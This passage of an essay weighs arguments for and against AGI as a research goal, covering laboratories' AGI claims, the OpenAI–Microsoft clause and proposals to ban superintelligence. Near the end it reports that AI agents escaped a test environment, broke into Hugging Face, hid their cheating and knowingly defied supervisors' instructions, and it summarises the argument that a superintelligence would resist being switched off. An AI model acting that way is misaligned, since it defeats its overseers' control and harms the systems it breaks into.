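Their mathematical argument has a similar limit. The "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, states that every method does equally well on average over all possible problems, so a method that does better on some must do worse on others. But most of those problems have no pattern, and nobody will ever need to solve them. The theorem rules out a machine that excels at everything, but not one that excels at the far smaller set of tasks people care about, many of which have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure and hurt when they compete for space in the network. Only comparisons between real systems can show which effect is larger.

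They propose superhuman adaptable intelligence, or SAI, as the goal. An SAI system could learn to beat humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. It would not need the skills in advance, and researchers would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new ones. The unskilled but quick-learning apprentice from the comparison of AGI definitions would score well, provided it ended up better than people, while the skilled but slow-learning office system would score badly.

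Learning time is easier to measure than performance on an ever-growing list of tasks, but tasks differ in importance, and the result depends on the weight each one gets. Suppose one system learns to read X-rays in 1 day and to drive a lorry in 30, while another needs 10 days for each. If the two tasks count equally, the second system learns faster, with an average of 10 days against 15.5. If X-rays have weight w and lorries 1 − w, the first system's average is 30 − 29w, so it learns faster when w is above about 0.69. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the tasks beyond human ability to those with "utility", but they leave utility undefined and regard the choice of definition as largely separate from their argument. That choice is essential to the measure, and putting it off looks a lot like generality debt.

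Goldfeder and colleagues also want SAI to turn researchers away from the dominant method, in which a model produces its answer one small piece at a time. If each piece goes wrong with probability e, the chance that n pieces are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, that chance is 37% after 100 pieces and about 0.004% after 1,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that one uncorrected error spoils the whole answer, so it doesn't fit a system that checks its work, such as an AI agent that runs its code and fixes what fails. The group prefers world models, which let a system simulate what would happen next and plan accordingly. LeCun was already arguing for these in 2022. A goal can suit its proposers' methods and still be good, but the idea of a goal lottery is a reason to check such coincidences.

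SAI is not a smaller goal than AGI either. A system could meet the Charter's definition of AGI by doing most economically valuable work, whereas SAI must be able to learn everything humans can do, and more. Anyone who thinks AGI is too distant or too dangerous to pursue has at least as much reason to object to SAI.

### Teams of specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) describes how such specialists might work together. Each would be a small language model that learns a single domain from carefully chosen sources and from explicit structures such as knowledge graphs, which record facts as links between concepts. A more general model, the orchestrator, would divide up each question and pass the parts to the right specialists.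 To evaluate a new drug, for example, it might use a legal model and a biochemical one, which would then reconcile their findings. Belova and colleagues expect the system to use far less energy than one giant model, perhaps little enough to run on a phone, because only the relevant specialists would run. They think a growing library of specialists could approach the breadth of AGI and make a single all-purpose model unnecessary.

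Using a team of models instead of a single model changes the design more than the goal. The team would still be AGI if it met OpenAI's definition.

The hard part of the new design is the orchestrator, which has to detect when a question falls outside the specialists' limits. MYCIN worked because its users had the common sense to do this themselves. The orchestrator would have to recognise, for instance, that the question about the drug also depends on whether patients will remember to take it, even if none of the specialists covers forgetfulness. As the questions become more varied, the orchestrator needs more of the general intelligence that the design was supposed to make unnecessary. Conversely, Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a single broad system might keep up with specialists if it specialises internally, as some large models do by sending each query to different parts of the network.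 The dispute between one general system and many narrow ones is then mostly about what counts as one system.

### One goal or many

Both groups of critics think AI research has become too uniform, but they recommend opposite solutions. Goldfeder and colleagues want SAI to be the field's "idée fixe" and believe that precise measurement is one of the strongest causes of progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues distrust any single goal for the field, whatever it is called, and they expect a single measure to lead researchers to compete for high scores.

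The two groups view Chollet's work very differently. Goldfeder and colleagues say his definition of intelligence is the closest to theirs. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suspect his ARC tests may do more harm than good, because the attention they attract makes them another benchmark to chase. A field that adopted SAI would need a test like these, and laboratories would compete on it.

They also differ over who should decide which tasks matter. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues treat this as a central question and think the people affected should help answer it. Goldfeder and colleagues leave it for other work, so a laboratory could adopt SAI without consulting any outsiders. That is much of what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues wanted to prevent by describing the six traps.

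### What the AAAI survey can show

Critics of AGI as a goal often cite a survey of 475 respondents by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). AAAI (2025) reports that 67% were from academia and 19% from corporate research. About 20% of all respondents were students, and 53% were based in North America. O’Donovan and colleagues quote AAAI's finding that 77% put "an acceptable risk-benefit profile over the direct pursuit of AGI", while the other 23% preferred direct pursuit. In the same survey, 76% rated scaling "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

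Salvaggio takes the 77% as a sign that most of these experts agree that AGI distracts from better-defined goals. The question can't show that, because its two options are compatible. A researcher could want to build AGI and also want its risks and benefits to be acceptable, and few people would say they preferred an unacceptable balance. The popular option is also a condition that any project might have to meet, rather than a specific goal. Choosing it doesn't mean wanting AGI research to stop, either. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), the majority either did not support a halt or thought that nobody could enforce one.

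When forced to choose, about three in four of these respondents gave the balance of risk and benefit priority over the pursuit of AGI, so a laboratory that makes AGI its overriding aim can't claim to speak for them.

The 76% figure measures opinion about methods and is weak evidence about goals. Someone who thinks bigger versions of current systems won't be enough has a reason to look for new ideas, as McCarthy wanted people to do. Many respondents seem to have had an alternative in mind, since 61.8% of those who answered estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit facts and rules. Their answers also predate GPT-6 Astra.

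Another reason for caution is that respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. AAAI warns that the results on AI with a physical body may be biased because respondents selected themselves. If only 31% answered the AGI questions too, the 77% would be about 113 people, probably those with the strongest feelings about AGI.

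### Would specific goals do better?

Vague goals have served other sciences well. Biologists still disagree about what life is, but they worked out the structure of DNA anyway. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues can accept this example, since they don't object to ideas just because they are contested. Biologists tested narrower claims that could be proved false without a definition of life. So a vague final goal does little harm as long as more specific goals guide the daily work.

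McCarthy and Nilsson would have agreed, because they also wanted researchers to work on well-chosen intermediate problems. The remaining disagreement is over how to choose them. Researchers who pursue AGI directly pick the problems that bring it closer, even if solving them helps nobody in the meantime. The critics want each project to be worthwhile even if AGI never comes. This standard limits what is lost if AGI fails, but it counts against any project whose main value is to make a later one possible.

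Some people defend AGI as a goal because it inspires ambitious science. Salvaggio replies that there are plenty of other ambitious challenges, such as crises in public health, climate and democracy. That is true, but a student fascinated by minds may not be as drawn to these problems.

The critics' own overarching goal is harder to defend, because "benefiting people" is no more specific than AGI. AAAI notes that moral philosophers disagree about what "beneficial" means, and a program that replaces radiologists might benefit patients and harm radiologists. OpenAI's mission already makes much the same promise, yet Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the company as an example of two traps, so the promise alone can't do much to prevent them. The critics reply that researchers already have good ways to tell whether a technology meets the needs of a particular group, such as patients, and that democratic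 procedures can deal with conflicts between groups. This makes the goal easier to apply to a single project than to a whole field. But a dispute about what benefits people is at least about something that matters for its own sake, unlike a dispute about whether a system deserves to be called general.

People can also choose specific goals because they are convenient, as McCarthy thought the chess programmers had done. The critics' own examples support him. They say researchers chase top benchmark scores for reputation and money, without good scientific or social reasons, and hardly any goal is more specific than a benchmark score. Salvaggio complains that AI research concentrates on consumer data and social media because the data are easy to get. Specificity makes a bad goal easier to recognise, but it doesn't stop anyone from choosing it. For that, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues rely on their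 other two recommendations, which are to pursue many goals, so that one bad choice does less damage, and to include more people in choosing them, so that somebody is more likely to object. Both depend on whether the people who control the money and the computers are willing to share them.

Even a fair process for choosing goals might miss some useful ones. A hospital that pays for an X-ray program is unlikely to pay for research on common sense. A bank or a weather service is unlikely to pay for it either, though all of them would benefit from it. The critics could answer that common sense can be one of the many goals, and pluralism does leave room for it. But someone would still have to add it, most likely a researcher who wants to build a machine with general intelligence.

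## The case against claiming AGI when nobody knows how close it is

Someone can think AGI is a good goal and still object to how laboratories talk about it. Critics complain that "we are building AGI" suggests the laboratories have a design and a rough completion date, as a company building a bridge would. They think the laboratories are more like a charity looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, which nobody assumes has either. The complaint doesn't apply to McCarthy, who named the goal and then told his audience that it might take 5 years or 500.

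Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would deny that his company is in the charity's position. In the spring of 2026 he told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that OpenAI had settled the debate over how far text-based models can go, and said "it is going to go to AGI". He was claiming to know the route. But when Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on those models, Brockman said it absolutely might, and that a company in this field has to make a bet. The bet may well be a good one, but calling it a bet suggests he is less sure of the route than engineers usually are of a bridge design.

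### What would justify each claim

The projects a laboratory gives up can show that it is trying to build AGI. OpenAI dropped its video generator, Sora, because Sora works differently from the GPT models and the company didn't have enough computing power to pursue both. This is some evidence that OpenAI is sincere about its aim, but it isn't conclusive, since businesses were also eager to pay for the coding and office tools that OpenAI kept.

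A laboratory that says AGI is close needs a definition of AGI and some way to estimate how much work is left. Rapid progress isn't enough, because the time left also depends on how much work remains. The claim that AGI has arrived should be easier to check, even though it sounds bolder, because it involves no prediction. It requires a definition and a test, preferably run by someone with no financial interest in the result.

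Different listeners rely on different claims, and investors care most about how close AGI is. Someone who invests expecting AGI in two years may be ruined if it takes twenty, even if the laboratory was honest about its aim. In *Startups and academics clash*, Barfield (2025) observed that predictions of AGI help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware and energy. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies had made big investments which "have to pay off", and suggested that even their warnings of danger serve to make people depend on them.

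How close AGI seems also matters to recruits. Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, suggested to Barfield that people optimistic about current methods are more likely to join the companies using them. If he is right, the employees best placed to correct an exaggerated claim are also the most inclined to believe it.

Legislators have to decide how urgently to act. According to TNW's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), the US government's review of new models was voluntary when Astra came out, and the European Commission could evaluate a model only once it was on the market. A legislator who thinks AGI is decades away might leave those arrangements alone, while one who thinks it arrived in September would want to know why nobody had to approve it first. Everyone else also has to make decisions, such as what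 to study, and most people will know only what they have read about AGI in a headline.

### September 2026

By the time OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age. Yet in an interview released in late August, he had given the end of 2026 as his date for AGI, according to *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. If the term is as poorly defined as he thinks, nobody will be able to tell whether he met that date.

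Brockman presented Astra to reporters on September 3. Siegler (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman admitted AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era."

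He was more careful than that slogan suggests. Android Authority noted that he gave only his personal view that AGI was here and did not declare it on OpenAI's behalf. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) added that he left users to decide for themselves. But TNW reported in its headline that he said AGI had arrived, and Siegler predicted that every headline would use the slogan. A company president who has given hundreds of interviews can predict that too, so it is fair to hold him responsible for the slogan as well as the caveats.

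Brockman gave a fuller explanation in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. This claim is much better than the slogan because it gives a rough period and allows for different definitions, but he offered no evidence of where most people's thresholds lie.

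Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told investors on an earnings call in late August that AGI had been achieved "for many tasks", 凤凰网 reported. The phrase is odd, because the word "general" was supposed to exclude being good at many tasks and bad at others. A few days after Astra's launch, he dropped the qualification and wrote that "AGI has arrived". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that this was his second such announcement of the year. Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, with 400,000 more on the way. Huang's interest in selling chips doesn't make him wrong, but it would matter less if he had named a test that other people could run.

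Two Australian specialists responded to Brockman in Information Age. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such examples would refute the claim that Astra matches all human cognitive abilities, but not a claim based on OpenAI's Charter, because a system could fail at many tasks a child can do and still do most paid work better than people.

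Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, questioned the definitions of AGI. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. She does not believe Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But her premise supports only the conclusion that nobody can show whether Astra is AGI. That is still a problem for Brockman and Huang, because they made the claim.

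### From 70–80% to "there" in five months

In his spring interview with Kantrowitz, Brockman said he was "70-80% there" and acknowledged that deciding what counts as AGI was more a matter of "vibe" than science. By September he thought OpenAI had reached it.

He can't have meant the percentage as a share of the time required. OpenAI was a little over ten years old that spring, so at a steady pace the remaining 20–30% would have taken another two and a half to four and a half years. Progress may have sped up, or the last part may have been easier. Brockman also said that by his own definition OpenAI was almost there already. So the September claim doesn't prove the spring estimate wrong, but an investor who took "70–80%" as a measurement would have learned very little about when to expect the rest.

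The more useful part of the interview was a prediction that other people can check. He said that within a couple of years AI would be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, although it would still be far better at some than at others. According to OpenAI figures collected by the AGI Society, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well AI systems operate a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Neither score looks high enough to count as "almost any" task, though a proper comparison would need to include how well people do on the same tests.

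### What Astra's results show

Most of the argument over evidence concerned ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it selects, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning. Memory mattered more than reasoning effort, since even with the reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, far above its best score without it.

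The standard set-up is fairer for comparing different companies' models, but the higher score is arguably better for comparing Astra with people, because a person playing a game doesn't forget every thought they failed to write down. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up, which Astra didn't do.

Many reports mistakenly mixed the two set-ups, comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had done so too. The proper comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. Nvidia had shown shortly before how much the surrounding software can improve a score. It gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a lasting memory and a supervisor that steered it away from repeating itself, and the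 unchanged model went from about 30% to a perfect score. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, pointed out that the perfect score was on the public demonstration games, not the full benchmark.

Astra also learned the games quickly. About 500 members of the public had played them first, and ARC Prize's human baseline for each level was the median number of actions used by those who completed it. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure, so the result is evidence against the view that AI can succeed only through huge amounts of trial and error.

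Astra's benchmark result doesn't settle whether it is AGI, even by ARC Prize's own definition, which is the ability to acquire any skill a human can as efficiently as a human can. Astra showed that efficiency in games with fixed rules and definite goals, but nobody has tested whether it extends to any skill a human can learn. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it kept to that. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize praised Astra in OpenAI's launch post as "a meaningful step change", while his colleague Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

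The AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed since Turing, and found that none is generally accepted. Nobody had tried Astra on some of them. For Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, the society could point only to evidence from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting one system with what another has done. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. The proof is therefore good evidence of OpenAI's progress, but much weaker evidence of what Astra, the model Brockman was presenting, can do.

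Under the Charter's definition, the most relevant evidence would be about paid work, and the launch offered little of it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* reported that one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work was missing. According to TNW, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra did much better than its predecessor on long pieces of office work but worse on a set of tasks weighted by economic importance. A system can do worse than its predecessor and still outperform people, so this doesn't refute Brockman's claim, but defending it under OpenAI's best-known definition would require other evidence.

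### The contract and the Charter

For several years, a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

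The Charter's definition was too vague for this purpose. The $100 billion profit threshold that reportedly replaced it in a 2023 agreement matched the most that OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to receive. This made sense as a contract term, because Microsoft would keep its rights until the investors could be paid in full. But it is an absurd definition of intelligence, since a very good advertising program might meet it while a brilliant machine whose owners gave it away might not.

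The clause also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of technological progress. Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in effect, and The Decoder reported the same. Four months later, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, which he could now do without starting a legal dispute. OpenAI had one less reason to exaggerate, but nobody outside the company was responsible for verifying its claims anymore.

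OpenAI's 2018 Charter, reproduced in the AI governance archive ETO Agora, also contained a promise that depended on how close AGI was. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that came close to AGI first, if that project shared its values and took safety seriously. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

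This was more precise than most statements about AGI, because it gave a probability and a period. But it left OpenAI to estimate the probability and to decide whether a rival's values were good enough. Barfield quotes Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, saying in early 2025 that AGI "could come as early as 2026". "Could" is weaker than "better than even", so OpenAI had no obligation to treat his statement as the trigger, and it is hard to think of anything a rival could have said that would have created one.

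In April, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out a new list of commitments for OpenAI. Euronews (2026) noted that the list doesn't mention OpenAI's old promise to step aside. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further, which leaves open who would stop and when. He also promised to explain any changes to OpenAI's principles, but the document doesn't explain this one. A defender could say that the old promise assumed a single winner, whereas several companies are now close together and there is no obvious project to step aside for. That may be true, but it would have been better to publish that explanation.

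### The argument from public warning

A laboratory that stopped talking about AGI could do more harm than one that talks about it too much. Suppose a company privately intends to build machines that can do most human jobs, but tells everyone that it makes office software. Its employees wouldn't know what they were helping to build, and legislators would have no reason to prepare. Brockman told Kantrowitz that if AI will change everything for everyone, people need to take part in the decisions, and that "it can't be something that's done in secret". Critics who call AGI talk marketing should consider that a company could take their advice and carry on with exactly the same work.

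A laboratory also should not wait until it is certain AGI is near before preparing for it. Suppose that preparation costs C and would prevent a loss of L if AGI arrives, and that AGI has a probability p of arriving in the next few years. On average, preparation prevents a loss of pL, so it is worth the cost whenever p is greater than C/L. If a programme of security repairs and retraining cost $10 billion and would prevent $200 billion of damage, it would be worth paying for at any probability above 5%. These figures are invented, but whenever the loss is much larger than the cost, preparation should start long before anyone is sure. O hEigeartaigh made the same point when he told Barfield that if there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030, "we'd put some time into planning for it".

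Preparation also takes time. If a law takes three years to pass, and work on it starts only when a laboratory becomes certain six months before AGI arrives, the country will have AGI for two and a half years before it has the law. If Brockman is right that AGI has no agreed moment of arrival, people who wait for everyone to agree before they speak will never speak.

This is a convincing defence of stating the aim and of discussing how close AGI is while still unsure, but it doesn't help Huang. The calculation needs an honest estimate of p, and someone who announces that AGI has arrived is telling people to treat p as 1. If p is 5%, a warning will be a false alarm 19 times in 20. The public can accept that if it was told "5%", but will resent it if it was told "soon". O hEigeartaigh says that talk of superhuman AI already provokes an "immune reaction" because it sounds like science fiction.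 Siegler expects premature declarations to feed the backlash against AI.

Some of the most useful warnings don't mention AGI. OpenAI classes a model as "critical" for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level, Axios reported, and the company delayed its release for more safety tests and gave only a small group access to its most powerful hacking abilities. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anyone running a similar company needed to know what those models could do, and a debate about whether they were AGI wouldn't have helped them.

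Specific warnings are also incomplete, because a laboratory can give them only about abilities it has thought to look for. People can learn something about future models from OpenAI's goal of automating most paid work. The public has good reason to want both specific warnings and statements of a laboratory's goals.

### Adding a probability and a definition

One compromise is for laboratories to state their aim, define it, and say how likely they think it is to be achieved by a certain date. A laboratory might announce: "We are trying to build a system that can do nine in ten office jobs as well as the people who now do them, without special training for each. We think there is a 30% chance that we or someone else will manage it by the end of 2028." The figures are again invented, but anyone who heard this would know what the laboratory wants and how unsure it is. Investors could see that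 the laboratory expects to miss the date, and legislators could see that a 30% chance is too high to ignore.

The compromise gives each side most of what it wants. Critics get a claim that can turn out to be false, and defenders can warn people before they are certain. It also deals with the complaint that nobody knows how close AGI is, because a laboratory that has no idea can give a very wide range, as McCarthy did. A precise percentage can make a guess look like a measurement, so the laboratory should explain how it got the number and what would change it.

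It is hard to get people to hear the qualifications. In November 2026, at a conference run by the news company Semafor, Altman was asked whether OpenAI's AI could now improve itself. He replied that, as with AGI, it was hard to draw a clear line between not having it and having it. A clip of the answer spread as an announcement that OpenAI had achieved AGI, according to 金融界's *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026), a report on a Chinese finance site. But Altman had gone on to say that OpenAI's systems were "absolutely not" designing their own successors without human supervision. If people can mistake that answer for a claim to have achieved AGI, they can also overlook a stated probability such as "30%".

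Avoiding the term "AGI" doesn't solve this either. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that in early December Altman predicted his company's coming models would be more intelligent than anything else known to exist. That prediction doesn't use the "irrelevant marketing term", but it is even harder to test than a claim about AGI.

A laboratory can also choose a definition of AGI that it expects to meet, or change its figures after publishing them. TNW reports that OpenAI changed five results in its Astra announcement this way. Astra's reported rate of false statements went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI thought such changes were normal in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should say what they changed and why. The same rule would be useful when companies change their forecasts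 or definitions of AGI.

It would be better still if someone else set the test in advance. Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had already proposed ten different tasks, and said that doing eight of them would be strong evidence of a system's generality. Marcus pointed to the list when Huang made his announcement. People can disagree with the choice of tasks, but Marcus can't quietly change them to suit a product launch. The expert panel in the Microsoft contract would also have been an outside judge, but the two companies dropped the clause before OpenAI gave the panel anything to judge.

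## The case against pursuing AGI while it cannot be made safe

Some people want laboratories to stop pursuing AGI because they might succeed. This objection becomes stronger the closer AGI is, while the complaint that laboratories exaggerate becomes weaker. People who object on these grounds can agree with McCarthy that the field has always wanted human-level AI, and even with Brockman that it has more or less arrived.

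In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about dangerous technologies, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it will be done "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 70,000 people have signed. They include the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, and Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

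The two conditions are independent, since a machine could be popular but uncontrollable, or safe but unwanted by most people. Consensus is a demanding standard, because a determined minority of scientists could keep the ban in place forever. Signatories can answer that a technology that might kill everyone should meet a higher standard than one that endangers only its users.

The statement doesn't mention AGI, and a person could sign it while hoping for a machine that only equals people. But many opponents of superintelligence want to stop before AGI, because AI research is intellectual work, and a machine that can do most of what people do could probably help design a better one.

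### Why control might fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the most pessimistic case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it scores well, rather than programming its behaviour directly, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will try to do in new circumstances. Yudkowsky and Soares think a system that behaves well in training could pursue a different goal once it has more options, much as people evolved a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, then invented sweeteners that supply almost none. They argue that a superintelligence with almost any such goal would have reason to take resources that people need and to stop people from switching it off. Because it would succeed, engineers would have to get its goals right the first time.

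They want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure it needs and on research into better algorithms. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that their proposed treaty has no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

Each step of their argument is plausible, but to be nearly certain of doom, someone would have to be nearly certain of every step. Someone who gave each of four such steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance of doom at 41%. That is far from certain, but it is still a much higher risk than people accept when they fly.

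In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which gives the argument some support. More than a thousand agents took part, looking for answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. So a system can represent an instruction correctly and still disregard it. But people found out and could learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that beyond some level of ability nobody gets that chance, and experiments on weaker systems can't easily show where that level is.

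### Useful machines that are not AGI

A ban might also lead to more deaths. In response to the book's title, Bostrom argues that everyone also dies if nobody builds superintelligence. He points out that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, many of which superintelligence might cure.

Opponents of AGI answer that medicine may not need it. Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is extremely capable, but it does one job and does not act on its own. Aguirre would let companies build powerful tools like this but limit computing power to keep them from building systems that combine all three.

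In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a more general tool called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would have no goals and take no actions. Researchers could ask it which drug would probably work. They could also have it estimate the chance that an AI agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and block the action if the chance was too high.

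A user can turn a tool such as Scientist AI into an agent with little extra work. He can ask it which steps would most probably make him rich, then write a program that carries them out and asks again. Businesses would pay for that program, so Scientist AI would need laws about what people may attach to it as well as good design.

Nobody knows how much of the hoped-for medical progress specialised tools could deliver. A ban on AGI would lead to few deaths if they could deliver most of it, but to a great many if stopping ageing takes a superintelligence.

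### A bill and a lawsuit

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The bill would also ban AGI, because its definition of superintelligence covers any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has already released, if Brockman is right about the model.

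The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. The sponsors could reply that companies ought to remove dangerous abilities from today's systems too, and their summary does assign the new department to supervise this. But anyone facing 20 years in prison needs to know in advance what is illegal, and "deceive humans" could cover a program that bluffs at poker. A limit on the computing power used in training would be much clearer, though it would miss any dangerous system trained with less than that amount.

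Others object that a rival would carry on. Trump told the United Nations that same week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The objection has force, but it doesn't always favour racing. Suppose a careful company's system would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless rival's would have a 15% chance. The careful company would reduce the risk by winning, but competing might make the rival hurry and raise its figure to 25%. If each were then equally likely to finish first, the overall risk would be 15%, the same as if the careful company had stayed out.

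The objection is also an argument for an agreement to pause or slow down. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as willing to support a pause or slowdown if others joined. Bostrom fears that a badly run moratorium would drive the work underground or into the military, but he thinks the United States and China might manage a limited one. Both would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors would check that the biggest computing centres were idle.

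Some employees of the laboratories endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It has not become law. Democrats won control of the next Congress in November, and Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority.

On November 12, four nonprofits asked a judge in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. They rely on California's unfair competition law, and their complaint lists developing AGI or superintelligence as an unlawful practice in itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). A day later, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. One of the four, the Alliance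 for Secure AI, had declined to endorse the Sanders–Casar ban seven weeks earlier because it wanted "a more measured approach".

Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the groups' complaint cites the companies' own acknowledgements that AI could destroy humanity. These acknowledgements make it hard for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but they don't prove that building AGI is illegal. Using them in court may also discourage executives from giving such warnings, since they could expect lawyers to quote them.

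### Jones on growth and extinction

Someone who accepts that AGI has both large benefits and a real chance of killing everyone needs a way to compare the two. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth.

In his simpler model, a society runs an advanced AI for T years. Consumption per person grows at rate g, and each year carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Survivors keep their higher consumption for ever. The society picks T to maximise

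e^(−δT) · u(c₀e^(gT))

The first factor is the chance of survival. The second is the well-being u that a person gets from consumption, which starts at c₀, with death counting as zero. Running the AI a little longer is worthwhile until the added risk outweighs the added growth, which happens when

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)·c) = g/δ

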